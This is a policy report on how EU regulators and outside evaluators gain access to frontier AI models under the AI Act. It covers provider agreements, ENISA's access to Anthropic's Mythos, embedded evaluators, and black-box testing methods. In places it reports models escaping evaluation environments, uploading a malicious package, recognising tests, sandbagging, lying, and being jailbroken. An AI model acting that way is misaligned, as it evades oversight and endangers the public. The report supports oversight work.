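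A company may also claim that the law of its home country forbids it to comply. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. An American company that has tested its model for nuclear risks with the US government may hold classified results that it can't show to EU regulators. The implementing regulation has no exception for such conflicts. A company could still argue that it did not withhold access by choice, but if EU regulators readily accepted this argument, any government could protect its companies from the AI Act by passing a secrecy law.

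Export controls are a particular risk for access to weights. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, but it could introduce another. An Estonian evaluator could then need a licence even to inspect weights on the provider's premises in California, because US export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. An American evaluator appointed by the Commission would not need one. The Commission could avoid this problem by using an API, but it would learn less about the model.

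## Access that providers grant by agreement

Outside organisations already test frontier models by agreement with the providers, without an access decision. Signatories of the Code of Practice have committed to some of this access, and two American companies have gone further by letting evaluators work inside their offices. The EU has also obtained models by negotiation, with mixed results.

### What signatories owe external evaluators

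A provider that has signed the Code's safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test its frontier models, in addition to testing them itself. This applies to each systemic risk, so a company may need one organisation to test for hacking and another for biological weapons. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, makes an exception if the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

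To use the second exception, the company compares the new model with a reference model. This can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that was already on the market when the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The new model qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm
- it scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
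- there is no other reason to believe that the risk is materially greater

This suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a company's strongest new model, which normally scores higher than the last one. But the company makes the comparison itself, and outsiders may never have tested the reference model. Small increases could also add up. If each of five successive versions scored two points higher on a hacking test than the one before, the fifth would score ten points above the original. The company has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, which could object.

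If neither exception applies, the company must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's internal states, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks. The company must also provide enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to find refusals or software bugs that make the model look less capable than it is.

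These terms would be generous for the hospital test. The evaluators could use a version of the model that does not refuse to attack the network, and read its reasoning to see why an attempt failed. The hundred attempts could take about six days, so the evaluators would have time to improve their tools and run the test again.

However, the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" let a company offer less access. It could provide only an API and argue that this was enough for the risk. The AI Office would at least find out, because the company's report must describe the access it gave, explain its choice of evaluator and include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company must send its own report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

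The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

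This may be the most useful part of the Code for local evaluators, because they can apply without waiting for a company to hire them. The twelve-person company in Tallinn could ask several providers for access and build a record of published tests. But the provider chooses among the applicants, and the exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### Providers that have not signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists most of the leading American developers as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duties to external evaluators. The list does not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was going the wrong way on AI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

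Article 55 still requires these companies to evaluate any frontier model they place on the EU market, but it does not mention outside evaluators. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests are good enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company can make its case by comparing its measures with the Code's, and may receive more questions and more requests to open its models for evaluation.

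Refusing the Code's terms should therefore make compulsory access more likely. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, so a company could leave if it found the Code's external evaluations more burdensome than the Commission's extra questions.

### The EU's wait for Mythos

The Code does not give public authorities access to models for their own tests. The EU had to negotiate with Anthropic to use Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

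Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to it under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had more than forty members, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to Techzine. Most of the first partners were American, but the UK AI Security Institute could also test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes.

European institutions soon demanded access too. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, but that no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because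 of the short notice.

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing as the first EU body, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

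ENISA then waited more than three months. The two sides first had to agree on how to keep the model secure once Europeans had access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, heise online reported. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* adds that the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos in mid-June. It is unclear how much of the delay this caused.

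On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos. The confirmation came five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after selected partners received Mythos 5.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, which never released Mythos generally, but it shows how much the timing of voluntary access varies between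 companies.

### What ENISA may do with the model

Members of Glasswing may use Mythos only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine. ENISA can presumably look for flaws in the software that European institutions and power companies depend on, so that they can be fixed before attackers find them. The Commission said ENISA was testing the model, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA has. If that configuration refuses to carry out certain attacks, ENISA's results may reveal little about what Mythos could do without safeguards.

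ENISA's work is not an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission has not announced appointing ENISA as an expert, and Anthropic granted the access after discussions, not in response to an access decision.

If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could shut down a hospital's network and was free to share the result, the Commission would have good reason to open an evaluation. It could not demand mitigation under Article 93 on the basis of that result alone. ENISA already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so it could easily pass the result on if its agreement with Anthropic allowed this, but the terms of that agreement are not public.

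The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the internet during misconfigured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. ENISA can use its agreed access to test whether the model can write such a package, but investigators need Anthropic's records and staff to learn how the model reached the internet and why nobody stopped it.

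### What British and American evaluators get

The UK AI Security Institute also needs the provider's consent to test models before release. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give it pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, a later version. A government institute that has tested one model may therefore not get access to the next.

Some private evaluators now have much deeper access than ENISA. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and decided which parts of it METR could publish.

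In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

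These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose these removals and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

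Readers can therefore see that the report's conclusions rest partly on hidden evidence, but they cannot check that evidence. If the AI Office needed the missing material to assess whether Anthropic complied with the Act, however, it could request that material under Article 91, and its officials would have to keep it confidential.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules for them. Each works on site in a secure environment, within an agreed scope, and the rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

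Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail. The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and its use of them | Ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did |
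| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | Four months, with six people | Public reports; Apollo can explain its working conditions and their limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks | Findings for both the company and the public |

OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's 12 September pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

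The main argument for embedded evaluation is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. An Article 92 evaluation would have trouble detecting either kind of problem, because it gives evaluators access to the model but not to the company's staff.

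Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion because it sells evaluations and wants to be an embedded evaluator. The argument is still convincing when applied to agents that escape during testing.

A critic who writes as SE Gyges doubts that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can check it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but METR still cannot stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

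### No comparable terms for local evaluators

None of OpenAI's four assessors is based in the EU. Apollo Research is British and the other three are American. Anthropic works with METR and SecureBio, which are also American, and with the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture could formally count as local because its parent company is registered in Dublin. But Faculty, its London AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has French founders and a Paris office but is an American company. No specialist evaluator from an EU member state has yet announced terms like METR's or Apollo's.

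This gap could widen because embedded teams learn how companies train and monitor their models, which makes them the obvious choice for the next assignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, compared with €9 million for the AI Office's entire tender. If little of that money reaches organisations in the EU, local evaluators will fall further behind.

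### Two European plans

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. The AI Office has begun to work on these questions. On 27 November it invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop in January 2027.

The European Commission asks whether evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records. It also asks who should settle disputes about scope, on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the redacted material affects its conclusions. METR's November report included such a statement, so the Office has at least one example to follow.

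The Office wants to know how it could take account of work that evaluators cannot show because they have signed confidentiality agreements, a question that matters particularly for local evaluators. Crediting such work would be fair to METR and Apollo, but it would also favour organisations that companies have already given access. The Office could offset this by recognising work on open-weight models, which European researchers can do without permission.

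The workshop may influence how the AI Office interprets "adequate access" under the Code, but it will not create a right of access. It may also influence a later version of the Code, though signatories would have to accept any new version.

In October, Hungary proposed a much stronger arrangement in an informal discussion paper that called for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous, as Bede (2026) reports for the Hungarian news site 444. On 1 December, the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take up the idea.

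The proposal addresses the right stage of development, since the summer's incidents happened during testing. But the EU would need a new law to impose it, and such a law could not easily stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The EU could threaten to keep the finished model off its market, or persuade other governments to support the plan. Tanács also called for an international agreement, which is probably a more realistic way to place EU experts inside American companies.

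### Agreement or compulsion

Access by agreement can be deeper and faster than access through an access decision. METR's team can talk to Anthropic's staff and examine internal systems over a long period, and OpenAI gave ENISA access to a new model in about a week. An access decision requires more procedure, and the company may challenge it in court.

When access depends on an agreement, the provider can choose a narrow scope, an evaluator it likes or a convenient time, and it can withdraw access later. This matters for cyber defence as well as supervision, since the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that tools like Mythos help defenders only if access to them stays reliable. By contrast, an access decision lets the Commission choose the evaluators and the model, and the provider cannot redact the evaluators' findings before the Commission sees them.

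The two approaches can overlap, because a company may agree to something it expects the Commission to order anyway. In May a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once its powers took effect, IAPP reported. ENISA received Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date. However, Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the powers began, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

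Agreements therefore work best for identifying issues that the AI Office can then investigate. If METR or Apollo reported that a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the AI Office could write a narrow access decision to check that finding, with much less guesswork about what to request. It should appoint different people to run the test, so that METR and Apollo would not be checking their own findings.

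This division of work would suit local evaluators, who have few ties to the providers. But they need to practise on frontier models before the Commission depends on them, and the Code's free access after release is their best opportunity. Without a new law or an access decision, the AI Office could already ask each signatory which evaluators it has admitted under that rule and how many are from the EU.

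## Testing a foreign model without the provider's help

An evaluator can test any frontier model on the market without special access from the provider or an appointment from the Commission. The AI Office would have to work in much the same way if a company defied an access decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to get deeper access. Such tests can prove that a model does something dangerous, but they can seldom rule out dangerous behaviour.

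### What an evaluator can do alone

The simplest method is to buy ordinary access. The twelve-person company in Tallinn could then connect a closed American model to its replica of a hospital network and see whether the model, with its usual safeguards on, breaks in. Some providers have given outsiders access to more than the model's text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists access to the probabilities of the words in an answer, control over how the model chooses those words, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.

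If the provider has published the model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers. The provider then can't see the tests, block the tester or change the model halfway through, and another laboratory can repeat the work on the same files. The main obstacle is size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Anzen Research, a small group that audits AI models. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them requires about 20 of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. A small company would have to rent the chips, but a large European computing centre could easily spare them.

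Published reports are free to read, and their gaps can be informative. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, had reported no results on its hacking ability, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

An evaluator can also study records of real use. A European firm that builds on a foreign model may keep the prompts, its own instructions to the model and a log of the tools the model used. If the Irish recruitment firm shared these records, within the limits of data protection law, an evaluator could check how the model had treated thousands of real applicants. The records would show how the model behaves outside an artificial test, but they would cover only what users happened to ask.

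Local evaluators already test foreign models without the provider's help. The French company Giskard compared 17 models in three languages and found that some of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave more false answers when users asked them to be brief. Giskard needed no special access because it was testing how the public versions behave. It built the test, called Phare, on an open framework that can run the same questions on any language model, according to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). This makes it easier for others to repeat the comparison.

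### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations show how much a government can learn without the developer's help. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their assigned tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

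Outside testing can also correct a developer's account of its model. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 46% on abstract reasoning, compared with 63% for Opus, and 44% on rewriting programs in another language, compared with 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

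CAISI explains its method most fully in its report on GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developer's interface, where results may differ. To check its set-up, it reproduced scores that the developer had published. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model, and both institutes found that its hacking ability was closest to that of Opus 4.6. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports the British result. The two institutes can check each other's results because both can run the same weights.

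A European evaluator could repeat much of this work, but not the comparison with the strongest American models. CAISI tested those with some of their safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. A local evaluator with an ordinary account would compare an unfiltered Chinese model with a filtered American one, and might wrongly conclude that the Chinese model was better at hacking.

CAISI also has a political role. When it announced the DeepSeek results, it quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be right, and anyone can rerun the public tests, but the EU has good reason to want its own measurements.

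The tests of Kimi K3 show how much easier it is to test a model with its weights. Moonshot AI launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their first results between those dates. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability therefore rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests once the weights were public.

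### Sources of error with hosted models

Testers access a hosted model through software the provider controls, so a low score could have many causes besides a lack of ability.

Safeguards can hide a model's ability from an outside tester. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters checked every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Depending on how the tester connected, a flagged prompt led either to a refusal or to an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluator Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% if Opus answered the refused questions and 56% if refusals counted as wrong. Neither figure shows what Fable 5 could do without the filters.

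Refusals are easy to see, but a switch to another model can be harder to notice, because one of Anthropic's tools recorded it only in a separate log. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic initially limited Fable 5's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and made the safeguards visible within days after researchers protested. A tester could easily mistake the effect of a hidden safeguard like this for a lack of skill in the model.

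Weak elicitation also lowers scores, but here the tester is at fault. Testers can detect it when a better prompt or tool raises the score. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, maths scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) notes that the phrasing of questions can change results substantially, and that results can vary across ten runs even when the questions are identical. An evaluator can check its set-up by trying to reproduce a score that the provider has published, but not if the provider has published none, as with GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

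A provider can also change a hosted model, or adjust its filters, without telling anyone. The hospital test could take almost six days, so the first and last attempts could involve different versions, and the combined score would then not accurately measure either one. To detect a change, the evaluator can repeat a fixed set of control questions throughout the test and compare the answers.

It may even be unclear which company's model is answering. Resellers offer many models through one interface, and can save money by passing requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, detect this with obscure factual questions. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, sometimes with the same mistake, while other models answer differently. The method works in three steps:

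- ask the provider's official interface many such questions and keep those with stable answers
- ask them again to measure how often the official model disagrees with its earlier answers
- put the questions to the reseller's interface and count the disagreements there

Suppose the official model disagrees with its earlier answers on 5 of 100 questions. Allowing for chance, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 12.6%, the 99% upper bound. If the reseller's model disagrees with those answers on 30 of the 100, it is almost certainly not behaving like the official one, because even a 12.6% rate would produce 30 or more disagreements less than once in 10,000 tests.

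In the main experiment, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 interfaces on six resale platforms. Once the questions were ready, a check of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, so even a very small evaluator could afford one before each test.

However, the method assumes that the official interface is genuine. It can show that a reseller's model differs from the provider's and, if the evaluator keeps the old answers, that the provider's own model has changed, but it cannot show that the provider gives the evaluator the same model as everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes comparing an interface with a copy of the model running on the evaluator's own computer, which requires the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*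 (2026) warns that checks based only on a model's outputs are often not very robust, and that many other checks need access that hosted services don't offer.

The provider also knows who its customers are, so it could suspend an evaluator's account or apply stricter filters to it. The evaluator might detect stricter filters by noticing a sudden run of refusals, or by finding that a second customer gets different answers to the same harmless questions. Anthropic lets people who do defensive security work apply for a verification programme if its filters on Opus models interfere with that work. A local evaluator could apply, but it would have to tell the company about its work.

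Testing a model on its provider's servers also exposes the test questions to the provider. Users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to use its private questions on those terms. The AI Office will have the same problem with its private tests unless it orders the provider to switch off the relevant logs.

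### Models that recognise tests

A replica hospital with no patients, no staff emails and one conspicuously marked file looks artificial. A model that recognises the test may behave more cautiously than it would in a real attack, or perform below its ability. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 recognised tests almost every time, even when it showed no misaligned behaviour, so recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. The audit also found that misaligned behaviour varied several-fold between two configurations of the model, and that some refusal figures partly measured the provider's filter. The audit is one small group's study of one model, but Anzen Research published its logs, so others can check the findings.

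An evaluator can check the model's written reasoning, if the provider shows it, for signs that the model recognised the test. The evaluator can also run a crude and a realistic version of the hospital test. If the model attacks the hospital more often in the realistic version, the crude version probably underestimated the danger. If the results are the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

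### Terms of service

The contract may forbid the testing itself. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, bar customers from using its services to develop competing products, including to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Running the hospital test would not obviously breach this clause, but using Claude's replies to train a detector of dangerous answers might. A provider's rules against misuse could also prohibit a simulated attack, even though it harms nobody.

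If a test breaches the provider's contract, the result can still be correct, but the provider may have grounds to close the evaluator's account or sue. A small evaluator might therefore avoid certain tests, and readers of its published results would not know which ones. The AI Office could ask the provider to give the Office's contractors written permission to test. If the provider refused, the Office would have a good reason to seek an access decision.

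Published weights come with licences. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan does not apply in the EU, so a local evaluator that downloaded the model would have no permission to test it.

### Why a clean result proves little

A model may fail to break in because of filters, poor prompts or detecting that it is being tested, so a failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. These factors make success less likely, so they don't cast doubt on a successful break-in. The evaluator still has to show which model it tested and rule out a faulty test, such as one that accidentally gave the model the password.

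Even a test without any of these errors leaves room for doubt. Suppose a model produces a harmful result with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of seeing no harmful result at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 trials:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful results in a million uses. The table applies the same rule to other numbers of trials, assuming each trial takes 5,000 seconds, as in the hospital test.

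| Trials without a harmful result | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful results this allows in a million uses | Time if trials run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 5.8 days |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 17 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 174 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 475 years |

Even with 20 trials running at once, the testing would still take about 24 years instead of 475, so an evaluator can't rule out rare behaviour on long tasks just by repeating the test.

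A short test could easily miss an ability, as Kimi K3's results show. The model completed the attack once in ten attempts on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. If its true success rate is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). CAISI and UK AISI could then have concluded that the model could not complete the attack.

On the benchmark of 41 tasks, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. If each task counts as an independent trial, 0 out of 41 puts an upper bound of about 7% on K3's success rate. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in the same piece of software, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, so the result is little evidence of whether K3 could exploit weaknesses in a hospital network. K3 did get all the way through the simulated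 company network once.

The bound applies only to the kind of input the evaluator tested. When CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Even thousands of trials in English would not have revealed the figure for Chinese. Similarly, running one prompt 300 times shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but little about how it responds to others.

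Attackers look for an input that works and then use it repeatedly, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. Vanschoren warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may circumvent them. He recommends adding expert red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release.

### What deeper access adds

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. The Commission has since gained the power to demand much deeper access. Researchers have begun to measure how much this access helps, and the benefit depends heavily on what the evaluator wants to know.

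In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained automated detectors for three tasks and varied how much access each detector had to the audited model. The last two rows of the table show the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random good one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Outputs only | With the model's internal values |
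|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | Accurate with enough queries and computing power | Error falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting that the developer secretly answered a different question | 0.50 | About 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies by a language model, with 3,000 examples | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A local evaluator can therefore audit a model for bias with an ordinary account, as long as it can afford enough queries. But if a company manipulates the answers it gives auditors, an auditor who sees only the final answers can't detect the manipulation by making more queries. In the experiment, the detector did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had.

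Access to internal values also made it easier to detect lies. A detector with 100 examples and access to one internal layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But the detectors did much worse on new types of lies. Even with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the detector was fitted too closely to the lies it was trained on.

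These experiments cannot show how much access evaluators need to test a frontier model. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input variables, and the language models in the third had at most 72 billion weights.

Deeper access does not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of testers to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team judged one of the five correctly before it was allowed to train the models, and two afterwards. Training brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. For the hospital test, the AI Office mainly needs to know whether the model can break in, so permission to train it would be useful even if nobody could prove that it had been underperforming.

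### Which duties an outsider can check

An outside test examines the public version of a model, while many of the AI Act's duties concern what the company does in private.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training content | Whether the summary exists and how detailed it is | Whether it is complete |
| Have a copyright policy | Whether the company's crawlers ignore a website's opt-out | What the company obtained in other ways |
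| Inform companies that build on the model | What a customer received, if the customer shares it | What the provider knew but left out |
| Keep technical documentation | Almost nothing | The documentation itself |
| Notify the Commission of very large training runs | Estimated computing power, if the provider publishes the model's size and amount of training data | The actual figure for most closed models |
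| Evaluate the model | Published results, some of which an outsider can reproduce | Unpublished tests |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Whether the public version's safeguards fail | The risk assessment, and risks from internal use |
| Track and report serious incidents | Incidents that victims or journalists make public | What the company knew, and when it told the AI Office |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Leaks and breaches that become public | The security measures |

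Outsiders can check mitigation better than the other frontier duties. If PRISM Eval's tool gets a forbidden answer out of a model, the safeguard against that answer has failed, even if it did well in the company's own tests. One failure does not establish an infringement, though, because the Act requires providers to mitigate risks, not to stop every possible attack.

Internal evaluations are much harder to check. An outsider who discovers a danger can't tell whether the company overlooked it or found it and released the model anyway. Even white-box access would not settle this, because an evaluator could have the model's weights without seeing the company's internal evaluation results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore puts those results in a separate category of access, along with source code and training data.

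Testing a model's answers reveals almost nothing about how well the company protects the model's weights. An evaluator could look for weaknesses in the company's computers, but this may be a crime without permission. The lack of a known leak is weak evidence of good security, because a thief has little reason to reveal the theft.

Incident handling is similarly hard to check. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach involved three invited researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The AI Office can demand the company's records under Article 91, but testing the public model will not show whether those records are complete.

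## Turning test results into a finding that withstands challenge

A dangerous ability does not in itself breach the AI Act. If a model breaks into the replica hospital in 30 of 100 attempts, the Commission does not yet know whether the provider broke a rule. To fine the provider, it has to connect the result to a duty the provider neglected. The Commission needs less proof to demand a safer model, but that proof has to come from an Article 92 evaluation.

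### What the Commission must prove for a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation

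Test results mostly help with the first of these, particularly with the Article 55 duties to evaluate a frontier model and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. If the Commission believes that a company's evaluation was inadequate, it has to establish what a state-of-the-art evaluation required at the time, that the company did less, and that it knew or should have known this. The hospital test can show that a competent tester finds a danger the company missed, but the Commission needs other evidence for the rest.

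The date a test was published matters because testing methods improve quickly. The Commission can hardly blame a company that released a model in March for not using a test that researchers published in October. It could blame the company for ignoring that test the following spring, since the duties continue after release. Article 55 also requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so a company that tested thoroughly but kept no record has still not met part of its duty.

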